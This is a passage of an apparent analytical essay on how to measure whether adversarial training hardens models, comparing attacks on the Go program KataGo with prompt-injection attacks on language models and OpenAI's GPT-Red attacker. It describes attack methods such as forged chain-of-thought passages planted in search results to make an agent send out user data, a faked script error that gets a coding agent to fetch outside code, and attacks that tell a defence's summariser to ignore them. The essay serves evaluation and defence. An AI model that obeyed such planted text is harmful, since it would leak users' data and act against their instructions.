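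The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against premature passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chances often dropped sharply only a move before the capture. This "cyclic" attacker won 95.7 percent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, meaning that KataGo examined about that many positions before each move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

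The attacker beat KataGo but lost to amateurs. Since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs, the results form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, even though KataGo plays at a superhuman level. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to start 0.08 percent of its training games from positions where the cyclic trick had already begun. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, adding about half as much computing as they had already used. It then used a slight variation on the same trick to win 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

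Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The third was to replace KataGo's type of neural network, which some people blamed for the weakness, with a transformer, the type behind most language models. After each defence, the team trained new attackers against the defended program.

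| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick, unrelated to rings | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The next attacker in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | One trained outside the series | 512 | 5% | 81% |
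| Transformer program | The 2022 attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The most instructive program is the one trained for nine rounds, which, with modest look-ahead, lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The attacker from outside the series started from an early version of the 2022 attacker that had not yet discovered the cyclic trick, but it still learned a form of it. To people, the variants within the series differed only subtly, and an amateur could defend against the final one by first capturing the small group of stones inside the ring. Against the outside attacker, an amateur only had to avoid filling the last empty point next to their own stones. KataGo made these mistakes even after training on a great many examples of rings.

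Its training did help. The outside attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096, where the original cyclic attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo 97 percent of the time. But the undefended KataGo won 66 percent of its games against the hardened version, so the training had weakened ordinary play, which wasn't inevitable in Go. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

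Later work on Go has not overturned these results. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed transformer layers into a Go network and had it play 720 games from openings that already contained a ring. The cyclic attacker's success rate was 24 percent, compared with 70 percent against a conventional network. But they used the 2022 attacker and didn't train a new one against their network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer had done even better against the same attacker, losing only 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After that attacker had trained against it, the transformer lost 78 percent of games, even with far more look-ahead.

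Results from other games are mixed. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), new attackers won about 100 percent of games against each of four strong Pokémon programs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested league training, a population method, on a fighting game. New attackers beat the resulting program about 94 percent of the time, hardly different from the 91 to 96 percent for two programs that had simply trained side by side. So keeping a population doesn't guarantee much protection in practice. In the bluffing game in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), however, a newly trained opponent's average winnings fell from about 1 unit per round to about 0.25 as self-play continued. That program used a self-play method designed to approach an equilibrium, which may explain the better result.

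### How far the comparison with language models goes

The basic set-up is the same for language models. A developer releases a model with fixed weights, and an attacker can keep learning from its responses. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), for instance, further training against GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model from the same family as Sol, raised an attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 6.1 to 45.0 percent.

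Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI pitted successive versions of an attacker from a trial run against successive versions of its target. Later attackers did better against almost every version, which is reassuring because it means the attacker wasn't just cycling through the same strategies. But the Go results show that a system can still be highly exploitable after this kind of steady progress. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, both sides also generally beat all their earlier opponents, yet the final KataGo lost to a new attacker.

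Two differences make robustness harder for language models than for classifiers or Go programs. First, the set S of allowed attacks is harder to define and search. For a picture, S can be a small, exactly defined region around the original. GPT-Red's rules limit where an attacker may write, but the attacker can write almost anything there, so S can't be limited to text within a small distance of a harmless email. Text also consists of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it smoothly in the most damaging direction, as it can a pixel. Without evidence comparable to the 100,000 restarts that ended at similar losses, a developer has little basis for saying that the search came close to the worst case. Second, a Go program only has to win, whereas Maria's assistant has to resist the hidden text and still follow her instructions, even though the two may look similar.

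Language models also have an advantage over image classifiers, which receive only the picture. Maria's assistant has a record of where each piece of text came from, and it can reason about whether the furniture shop is entitled to give it instructions. A rule about who is speaking would cover attacks that no attacker model has found, much as "capture the inside group first" works against several forms of the ring attack. Extra look-ahead, the closest thing a Go program has to reasoning, did make KataGo harder to beat, but the cyclic attacker still won 72 percent of games when the undefended program examined ten million positions per move. More reasoning may help a language model less than the Go result suggests, because GPT-Red learned to write forged passages that pass for the target's own thoughts.

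## Which measurements would show a general gain

The hardened KataGo looked secure against the attackers used in its training, and only an attacker from outside that training exposed how weak it still was. A low attack success rate for a language model can be misleading in the same way, so its value as evidence depends first on how much the test attacks differed from those used in training.

### A ladder of tests

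The tests in this table start with the training material and move steadily away from it.

| Test | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| The same attacker on the same tasks | The training worked on its own material |
| Stronger attacks by the same attacker | The target learned more than how to beat easy attacks |
| The same attacker on new tasks | The target did not just memorise the training scenarios |
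| The same attacker in a new domain | Resistance carries over to work in which the target never trained against attacks |
| Recorded human attacks | The target resists tricks that people devised against earlier models |
| A different attacker with live access | The target holds out while an outsider revises attacks against it |
| A fresh attacker trained against the finished target | An attacker with that method and budget could not learn a remaining weakness |

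Testing a model on tasks and domains left out of its training shows whether its resistance depends on the setting. Wallace and colleagues report that when OpenAI trained GPT-5.6, it held back one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. If a model that has seen forged reasoning only in emails also ignores it in a code file, it has learned something about forged reasoning that applies beyond emails. But GPT-Red still writes the attacks in these tests, so passing them is no evidence that the model resists tricks GPT-Red doesn't use.

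Recorded human attacks test a model against other people's ideas, but they tend to make a newer model look more robust than it is, because a typical collection contains attacks that worked on the models available at the time. GPT-Red's early attacks often succeeded against one target and failed against another, although neither target had been trained on them. Some of the improvement on recorded attacks may therefore come from switching models.

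Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a model can resist a fixed set of attacks and still be easy to attack. They tested Meta-SecAlign, a model its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Its reported attack success rate was 2 percent on the fixed attacks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The rate rose to 96 percent when Nasr and colleagues used a search program that rewrote its attacks according to the results. Part of the increase comes from the many tries a search makes, but a real attacker can search too.

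Researchers use "adaptive" for two kinds of attacker. In the terms used by He and colleagues, "iterative-adaptive" attackers revise an attack after each try, while "defense-adaptive" attackers know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a dummy request to summarise the material and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. Their search broke MELON 76 percent of the time without a description of the defence and 95 percent of the time with one. With the description, the search found attacks that included an instruction for any summarising program to ignore them. For a model hardened against GPT-Red, the equivalent would be an attacker who knows which tricks GPT-Red used most and avoids them.

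The test should also include human attackers. On a selection of scenarios and defences, human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition collectively broke every scenario, while the search program broke 69 percent. More than 500 people took part, so the comparison reflects what a crowd can find more than one person's skill. OpenAI's own live exercise used GPT-Red as the attacker, so it tested live access and new scenarios, but with a familiar opponent.

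A fresh attacker comes closest to measuring exploitability, but its failure is harder to interpret than its success, because it may have won too rarely to start learning. To address this, *Climbing the Hill* trains its attacker on easier targets first. A tester should do something similar and report how much compute the attacker used. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues argue, an evaluation can at most fail to prove that the defence is broken.

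These measurements aren't strictly ordered by difficulty, because a target could resist a new attacker on email and still fail against an old human trick in a coding job. The most convincing result would be resistance to an attacker that was absent from training, in a domain that was also absent.

### Attempts, scenarios and budgets

Two quite different hardened assistants could each give way to 0.05 percent of attempts, or one in 2,000, a rate that sounds very safe.

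In the first case, every scenario carries the same 0.05 percent risk per attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that a scenario survives 1,000 attempts is 0.9995^1000, or about 61 percent, so about 39 percent of scenarios break. In the second case, 1 percent of scenarios carry a 5 percent risk per attempt and the rest carry none. The average risk is still 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 percent, but only the vulnerable scenarios break, and they break early.

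| Attempts at each scenario | Scenarios broken if all carry equal risk | Scenarios broken if 1% carry all the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% | 1.0% |

The average alone isn't enough to tell these assistants apart, and they call for different responses. If the risk is equal across scenarios, a patient attacker will eventually get into almost any inbox. If it is concentrated in a few, the developer should find what those scenarios have in common. They might all involve forwarded forms, in which case the product could ask Maria for confirmation before acting on one.

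*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in jailbreak tests that varied the randomness of two older Llama models' answers. At most settings, the success rate for a single try stayed near 20 percent, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness. More requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one, while many of those with a higher chance had become less likely to succeed.

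Two success rates are therefore comparable only if both attacks had the same number of tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken ignoring this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. They found a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89 percent with 392 tries per request and another scored 31 percent with one. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time. In a separate experiment, the team sent harmful requests to a Llama model 50 times each without any jailbreak, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once.

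Testing every scenario thousands of times is expensive, so Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the result from a smaller test. They assume that the risk per try varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If a tester has measured the success rate within n tries, the rate within a larger number N is approximately:

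rate within N = 1 − (1 − rate within n) × (n/N)^α

The more requests there are with almost no risk per try, the lower α is and the more slowly the success rate grows. Suppose 20 percent of requests succeed within 100 tries. With α = 0.4, the formula predicts 68 percent within 1,000 tries, and with α = 0.1 it predicts 36 percent. In Feng and colleagues' jailbreak tests, such forecasts from 100 tries were off by less than 2 percentage points on average at 1,000 tries, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that rankings can reverse, as when one attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

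The formula implies that every request will eventually succeed, so it can't describe a hardened model that is truly safe in 99 percent of scenarios. It also assumes that attempts are independent, but GPT-Red learns from each query, so its hundredth attempt may be much stronger than its first. Direct measurements at several budgets are better evidence when a developer can run them.

Comparing attackers on equal numbers of attempts can also be unfair, because some attempts take more computing than others. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents an automated attacker whose attempts take about 0.6 seconds of graphics-processor time each, compared with about 14 seconds for a rival program, PIMiner. When both programs had the same total computing time, AutoPI's broadest search had up to 529 attempts per scenario and PIMiner had 32. The right comparison depends on what limits a real attacker.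 Computing limits someone who can test attacks privately on a copy of the system, while the number of attempts limits someone who risks detection each time.

### Small samples and imperfect graders

If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could still be above zero. The upper 95 percent bound is the largest rate p that would produce no successes at least 5 percent of the time. It satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 trials without a success, the bound is about 3 percent, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent.

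*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) shows why the bound is useful. The paper tested three versions of a small Llama model on some of AgentDojo's easiest tasks:

| Version | Attack success rate (95% interval where given) | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.24% (2.42–6.67) | 24.85% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.91% (0.30–2.42) | 31.82% |
| After preference training as well | 0.00% (none given) | 28.18% |

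The percentages are consistent with 14, 3 and 0 successful attacks in a test of 330 cases. If so, the upper bound on the last version's success rate is 3/330, or about 0.9 percent, the same as the rate measured for the version before it. So the improvement over the original is convincing, but the drop from three successes to none could easily be chance.

Repeated attempts at a few scenarios can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios and all 1,000 fail. The upper bound on the average risk per attempt in those ten scenarios is about 0.3 percent. But the test samples only ten of the inboxes an assistant might encounter, so up to 26 percent of all such inboxes could still be vulnerable. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for a sample this small.) If only 1 percent of scenarios are vulnerable, a tester needs to sample about 300 for a 95 percent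 chance of including at least one of them.

Relative differences between success rates also hide small samples. AutoPI's reported lead of "between 20% and 50%" over its rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5 comes from breaking six scenarios when they each broke four or five.

Graders cause a different problem, because more data doesn't fix it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true rate and the one a tester should expect to measure:

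measured rate = (share of real successes the grader catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a grader catches 90 percent of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of failed ones. If training cuts the true success rate per attempt from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, the measured rate falls only from 1.9 to 1.0 percent. The twentyfold improvement looks like less than a halving because almost everything the grader flags in the hardened model is a false alarm. The error grows when success is counted over many attempts. If false alarms are independent, a grader that wrongly flags one failed attack in 1,000 will mark 63 percent of safe scenarios as broken within 1,000 attempts.

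When the grader flags only a few attacks as successful, a person can check them all. Wallace and colleagues found one misgraded success this way in their test on recorded human attacks. This check removes false positives but doesn't catch successful attacks that the grader missed, so a sample of the attacks graded as failures also needs checking.

A grader can also make different errors on different models. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the grader judges 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. Because its mistakes differ between the models, the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent. A newly trained model may well write differently from its predecessor, so the tester should measure the grader's errors on both. Programs that check whether an email left the account avoid much of this problem, but they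 still need careful rules. The ban on pictograms, for example, counted Chinese characters as violations.

### What security costs in usefulness

*AutoDojo* (2026) shows that a low attack success rate can come with a large loss of usefulness. The paper tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro with and without PIGuard, a filter that screens material for injections. Without the filter, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in less than 10 percent of scenarios. With the filter, it succeeded in 0.0 percent, but benign utility fell by more than a third, from 89.5 to 54.4 percent, and an adaptive attacker still succeeded in 8.2 percent of scenarios.

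PIGuard is a separate filter, but training can produce the same trade-off. Benign utility doesn't detect whether a model abandons the user's task only when it notices an attack. Utility under attack does, but papers define it differently. AgentDojo counts a case only if the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects, while He et al. count any case in which the agent completes the user's task, even if it also carries out the attacker's.

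Suppose two assistants each handle 100 inboxes that contain hidden instructions. The first lists Maria's meetings every time but also sends out her tax return in ten cases. The second never sends out the tax return, but it leaves the task unfinished in 40 cases.

| Measure | Always finishes | Often gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 10% | 0% |
| Utility under attack, as He and colleagues define it | 100% | 60% |
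| Utility under attack, as AgentDojo defines it | 90% | 60% |

The choice between them depends on how much harm a leak would do, and a single column of figures in a developer's report can't settle it. AgentDojo's measure comes closest to what Maria wants, but it counts a leaked tax return and an unfinished list as equally bad, so it can't replace the attack success rate.

Neither kind of utility directly measures over-refusal, a model's tendency to reject harmless material because it resembles an attack. Ordinary test tasks may contain little that looks suspicious. A proper test would include the landlord's form, whose instructions Maria wants followed, a colleague's urgent but genuine request, and an article about prompt injection that quotes an example. The model should fill in the form, tell Maria about the request and summarise the article. A model that learned to treat every imperative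 sentence in an email as an attack could fail all three tasks and still do well on most benchmarks.

The mix of tasks also affects the attack success rate. In banking tasks, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence succeeded 66.7 percent of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9 percent of the time when the request was fully specified. So a developer could get a better score by testing mostly precise requests, even though users often want an agent so that they don't have to spell everything out.

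A weak model can also look secure because it can't carry out the attacker's task. To estimate this effect, Damianakis and Psounis gave their main target each malicious task 50 times, directly as a user's request. The share of tasks it completed at least once is a rough ceiling on any attacker's success rate. Without such a ceiling, a tester might mistake an improvement in the model's general abilities for weaker security.

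### Which techniques a test includes

A text of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) can take about 10^250 forms. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, so the sample needs to include the different ways of building an attack. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) propose a taxonomy for this purpose, called PIATLAS. It sorts attacks by how the text tries to get the model to act, regardless of where the attack appears or what the attacker wants. It has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

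| What the attacker changes | What this could mean in the furniture shop's email |
|---|---|
| The instruction itself | An order to drop Maria's request, or the shop's errand presented as part of it |
| Its apparent source | Text laid out like a system message or a tool's error report |
| How easy it is to read | The order in another language or an encoded form |
| The reason to comply | A false claim of authority or a made-up deadline |
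| The situation | A story or game in which the assistant carries out the order |
| The form of the response | A demand that the reply begin by agreeing |

Real attacks often combine several of these classes. To see what existing tests include, Damianakis and Psounis collected more than 440,000 attack texts from 20 public datasets and labelled several thousand. The usual agent benchmarks contained only two to four of the six classes. False sources, unreadable text and social pressure were far more common in attacks from a public contest against live defences than in the benchmarks.

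The AutoPI paper, by the same two researchers, explains why the gap matters. Suppose a test contains four kinds of attack, each of which succeeds in 1 percent of scenarios, and omits a fifth that succeeds in 60 percent. The test's average is 1 percent, and it stays there whether training cuts the fifth attack's success rate to 1 percent or raises it to 90, because the average doesn't include that attack. A more adaptive attacker helps only if it tries the missing technique, and rewarding an attacker for success gives it little incentive to switch from a technique that already works.

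Damianakis and Psounis want testers to report technique coverage, the share of classes, techniques and sub-techniques with at least one successful attack. They cite results from ASPIRE, an attack program, in which the version with the higher success rate had lower coverage. The version that focused on refining known attacks had a success rate of 45.5 percent and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the version that focused on exploring had a rate of 40.0 percent and found 81. A developer who judged them by success rate alone would choose the version that supplies a narrower set of training examples.

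Low coverage does not necessarily show that a target has become harder to attack. A technique may have no successes because the target resists it, because the attacker wrote poor examples, or because nobody tried it. A developer should therefore report how many attempts used each technique and how many succeeded. A technique also counts as covered after a single success, whether it works once in 1,000 attempts or every time, so developers should report coverage alongside success rates for each class.

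The percentage also depends on the taxonomy, since a different one could split one technique into several or merge several into one, even if the attacks stayed the same. PIATLAS excludes the placement and timing of attacks, so full coverage would provide no information about an attacker who plants text at several points in one task. PIATLAS presents the completeness of its six classes as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute.

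AutoPI's evaluation is also partly circular, because the program writes attacks from the same list that is used to score coverage. To limit this, the researchers had three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text without being told which attacker wrote it, and a label usually counted if two runs gave it. They also measured textual variety without using PIATLAS, and the results gave mixed support for AutoPI's lead. But they didn't train a target on the attacks, so their paper can't show that wider coverage leads to better hardening.

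### Finding out whether the training caused the gain

A model could pass every test on the ladder for reasons unrelated to its training against an attacker. It might reason better, or its developer might have changed the ordinary training data. The way to separate these causes is an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and keeps everything else the same. For the claim about GPT-Red, OpenAI would start from one partly trained copy of GPT-5.6 and finish it in several ways:

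- with no attacks, but the same amount of other training;
- with a fixed set of attacks from people and templates;
- with attacks from an existing model that OpenAI prompted but didn't train to attack;
- with GPT-Red's attacks.

If the model trained against GPT-Red did better than the one trained without attacks, some form of adversarial training helped. To show that automation helped, it would have to beat the model trained on fixed attacks. To show that training the attacker was worthwhile, it would have to beat the model trained against a prompted attacker.

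"Equal computing" in this experiment can mean equal numbers of training updates or equal total computing, including the large amount used to train GPT-Red. Giving every version the same number of updates isolates the quality of the attacks. Equalizing total computing would let the other versions put the same extra computing into more attacks or longer training. If the version trained against GPT-Red were the hardest to attack in the first comparison but not in the second, GPT-Red's attacks would be better, but training it would be a less effective use of computing than those alternatives.

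All versions also need the same safeguards, tools and reasoning effort during testing. If one runs behind a filter and another doesn't, any difference between them could come partly from the filter. Wallace and colleagues left out OpenAI's system-level protections in their live exercise with GPT-Red, which is the right choice for a claim about the model itself. They note that this makes success rates higher than real attackers would achieve.

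For the attack budget to be equal, each version needs its own fresh attacker, with the same starting weights, number of queries and amount of computing. A tester who trains an attacker against one version and replays its attacks on the others will make the others look safer, because the attacks fit the first version's weaknesses. Training also involves chance, so two runs with identical setups can produce models that differ in robustness. Training each version several times would show whether the versions differ by more than repeat runs of the same version do.

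This experiment would be very expensive on a flagship model, and a developer has commercial reasons not to finish three versions it expects to be worse. It is affordable on small models, where it can establish that the method works under controlled conditions. But a larger model may already resist the easy attacks from which a small one learns most, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

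## What OpenAI measured when it trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

OpenAI has not published such an experiment for GPT-5.6. It has published attack success rates for the finished model, mostly from attacks that GPT-Red wrote. Those rates are informative only if GPT-Red is a strong attacker, since almost any model looks robust against a weak one.

### How strong GPT-Red is

To compare GPT-Red with people, Wallace and colleagues made an internal copy of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition in late 2025. They replaced the human competitors' attacks with attacks written by GPT-Red, and the target was GPT-5.1 in both cases. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the humans.

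GPT-Red's training accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when the team prompted it to write one attack per scenario without testing the attack first. It did much better once it could test drafts with GPT-Red's query tool, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red tended to make more queries, but it also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number, so its training added skill. OpenAI doesn't say how many tries the humans' 13 percent is based on. The comparison shows what a program can do with many queries to a private copy of its target, but not how people would do with the same access.

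Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human testers in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't consider. People had little chance to show this in the test, since the scenarios and goals were fixed in advance.

GPT-Red also did well on longer tasks. The team gave it ten data-theft tasks against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. The attacker could choose which task to try next and apply what it had learned on earlier ones. Over three runs each, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red also succeeded at harder ones. GPT-Red also manipulated a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office.

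All of these targets were older or smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's failures against GPT-5.6 could mean that the target is stronger or that the attacker was poorly prepared for it. GPT-Red had adapted to GPT-5.5 and its predecessors during training but never to GPT-5.6, so it might have done somewhat worse against GPT-5.6 even if the hardening had achieved nothing. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't stop its attacks, though. When the team replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions it hadn't trained against, they worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

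### The results for GPT-5.6

This table lists the published results, starting with the tests closest to GPT-5.6's training. The results for forged reasoning, held-out attacks and recorded human attacks come from Wallace and colleagues. TechRepublic reported the exact rates for GPT-Red's attacks from an update to the GPT-5.6 system card, and MIT Technology Review got the figures for the strongest attacks from OpenAI. The last two rows are older tests from the system card, where OpenAI doesn't explain how closely they resemble the training attacks.

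| Test | What the figure counts | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Attempts that succeed | | 0.05% |
| Recorded forged-reasoning attacks | Attacks resisted | 5.2% (GPT-5.1) | 95.9% |
| Some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Attacks that succeed | Over 90% (GPT-5) | Under 23% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding | Attacks resisted | | Above 50% on the worst test, 89% on the best |
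| GPT-Red attacking live in the copied competition | Attempts that succeed | | 3.77% |
| Recorded human attacks from that competition | Attacks resisted | | 100%, after one grading correction |
| Attacks in search results and function calls | Score out of 1 | 0.697 (GPT-5.4) | 0.910 |
| Attacks in connected apps such as email | Score out of 1 | 1.000 (GPT-5.5) | 1.000 |

At the end of training, scores on several held-out tests ranged from above 50 percent to 89 percent. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show an improvement over the course of training.

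GPT-Red's 84 percent against GPT-5.1 and its 3.77 percent against GPT-5.6 both come from the copied competition, but they also can't be compared directly to show a more than twentyfold improvement. The first figure is the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke, the second is the share of its attempts that worked, and OpenAI has not given a scenario figure for GPT-5.6 on this test. Wallace and colleagues do report the success rate per attempt for a series of models starting with GPT-5.3, and it fell with every release.

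OpenAI also says in its announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier. The announcement doesn't name the earlier model or give either model's failure rate.

### Why one model has such different scores

OpenAI classes forged reasoning as a kind of direct injection. About 4 percent of the recorded forged-reasoning attacks succeed against GPT-5.6, compared with 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections overall. This roughly eightyfold difference comes at least partly from how OpenAI chose the attacks. The recorded attacks come from a training run in which the attacker had specialised in strong attacks of this kind, while the overall figure averages every attempt GPT-Red made, including many that were unlikely to succeed.

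The overall figure also depends on how an attacker uses its queries. OpenAI divides the number of successful attacks by the number of queries the attacker sent to the target. GPT-Red uses many of those queries to gather information, as in its search for the secret PIN. Suppose an attacker uses 49 queries to learn how Maria's assistant treats different kinds of email and sends its real attack on the fiftieth. If that attack works in half of all inboxes, the success rate is 1 percent per query and 50 percent per inbox. A more careful attacker can therefore have a lower success rate per query while breaking into more inboxes.

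For the same reason, 3.77 percent could describe very different levels of security. If each attempt independently had that chance of success in every scenario, an attacker would break 44 percent of scenarios within 15 attempts and 98 percent within 100. If attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the share broken would stay below 4 percent however many attempts the attacker made. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that a sizable number of attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. OpenAI could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing the share of scenarios broken after each number of attempts.

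Indirect injections are also harder to resist than direct ones. In OpenAI's direct tests, a developer sets a rule and a user tries to make the model break it, so the model can follow the rule whatever the user writes. In an indirect test, the material that contains the attack usually also contains something the model needs. Maria's assistant can't ignore the furniture shop's email, because it might contain a meeting announcement, so the assistant has to use some of the text and disregard the rest.

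Finally, some of the failures may not be real. Wallace and colleagues write that ambiguous tasks and grading errors sometimes keep any model from reaching 100 percent. This could explain part of the weakest held-out score, but they don't estimate how much. OpenAI cleaned up the grading of its direct tests before adding GPT-Red's results to the system card. If the earlier direct tests counted harmless answers as failures, the newer ones will show lower attack success rates for every model, so their results can't be reliably compared with the older ones.

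### What OpenAI held out of training

The held-out tests are the best evidence in the paper that GPT-5.6 generalized beyond its training examples. In one of them, the team ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on an existing model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.

This test is harder than the usual random split, which would put attacks of every strength in both the training and test sets. A model that had learned to resist only clumsy attacks would pass a random test at a rate close to the share of clumsy attacks in its training set, but would do badly on the stronger half. GPT-5.6 passed more than half the time on every held-out test.

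The split doesn't guarantee that the test attacks contain new ideas. GPT-Red often writes several versions of one trick, as it did in the car-brand example. If the team had ranked a batch like that, the one weak wording would have gone into training and the four strong ones into the test. A model that passed would have learned to recognise stronger wordings of a trick it had already seen. That is useful, since real attackers also reword things, but it is a smaller achievement than resisting an unfamiliar trick. The team could have measured resistance to unfamiliar tricks by sorting the attacks by technique and reserving some techniques for the test.

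The ranking also used a model other than GPT-5.6, and attacks fitted to one target often fail on another. So some attacks in the top half were probably strong only against the ranking model, which would raise GPT-5.6's score even if training had not hardened it.

Withholding agentic coding from the training was a more demanding test. Coding agents read files, run commands and install packages, so an injection can do a lot of damage, and the attacks look different from those in email. In one attack, for example, GPT-Red faked an error message from a project's own checking script to get the agent to change the script so that it would download a program from an outside address. GPT-5.5 made the change, while GPT-5.6 found another way to run the check and continued the user's work. If GPT-5.6 learned to do this from attacks on browsing and email, its resistance carried over to a new kind of work.

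GPT-Red wrote the attacks in all of these tests. The two sets written by people are less demanding in other ways. The attacks from the 2025 competition are fixed texts written for earlier models, which had already learned to resist many attacks of that kind. GPT-5.6 resisted all of the competition attacks. The other set comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players tried to talk a model into granting access without the password. Wallace and colleagues used it along with five sets of machine-written direct injections, and GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on all six. But the game's dataset dates from 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train against its tricks, deliberately or not.

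### Forged reasoning

The largest improvement in the table, from 5.2 to 95.9 percent, is against an attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. A chain of thought is the set of notes that a reasoning model writes to itself before it answers. In the example from Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red controls one result of the target's web search. It fills the result with plausible content, then adds a passage in the style of the target's notes. In that passage, GPT-Red invents a policy, argues that it applies and concludes that the target should run a command that sends out a user's data. The target then refers to the passage as its own earlier thinking and runs the command.

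In MIT Technology Review, Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's creators, compared the trick to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already verified it. The target doesn't check the conclusion because it appears to have already done so.

OpenAI first presented this as a type of attack that its researchers had never seen. After the magazine published its article, a second team said it had developed a very similar attack, which it called chain-of-thought forgery. That attack had been part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025 to find weaknesses in one of its open models. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had found its version before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post, and updated the GPT-Red paper to credit Ye and colleagues with concurrent work. The order of discovery rests on OpenAI's account, and neither the article nor the paper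 dates GPT-Red's discovery.

Human attackers found the same trick on their own, which matters more for the question of hardening. The trick also worked on many models, so at least some of GPT-5.6's training addressed a real threat. An attacker model might easily have filled the training set with oddities that no outsider would ever try.

A score of 95.9 percent doesn't show how GPT-5.6 resists the attack. The model could have learned that text in a search result is never its own thinking, or it could have learned to treat a certain terse style as suspicious wherever it appears. Ye and colleagues separated these possibilities in older models by changing the style of a forged passage while keeping its argument. OpenAI has not published a similar test of GPT-5.6.

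Some of GPT-5.6's notes lend some support to the better explanation. Wallace and colleagues print eight examples, which they describe as random, each showing how GPT-5.6 and an older model responded to the same attack. In one, GPT-5.6 writes that it must ignore the injected text because it came from a tool and is untrusted. This is the rule the instruction hierarchy calls for, and it would work against any wording. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model writes before a rewarded outcome, so a model can learn to write such a sentence when it meets something familiar. GPT-Red wrote the attacks in these examples too, so they can't show whether GPT-5.6 would write the same sentence about a different kind of attack.

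### Whether GPT-Red caused the improvement

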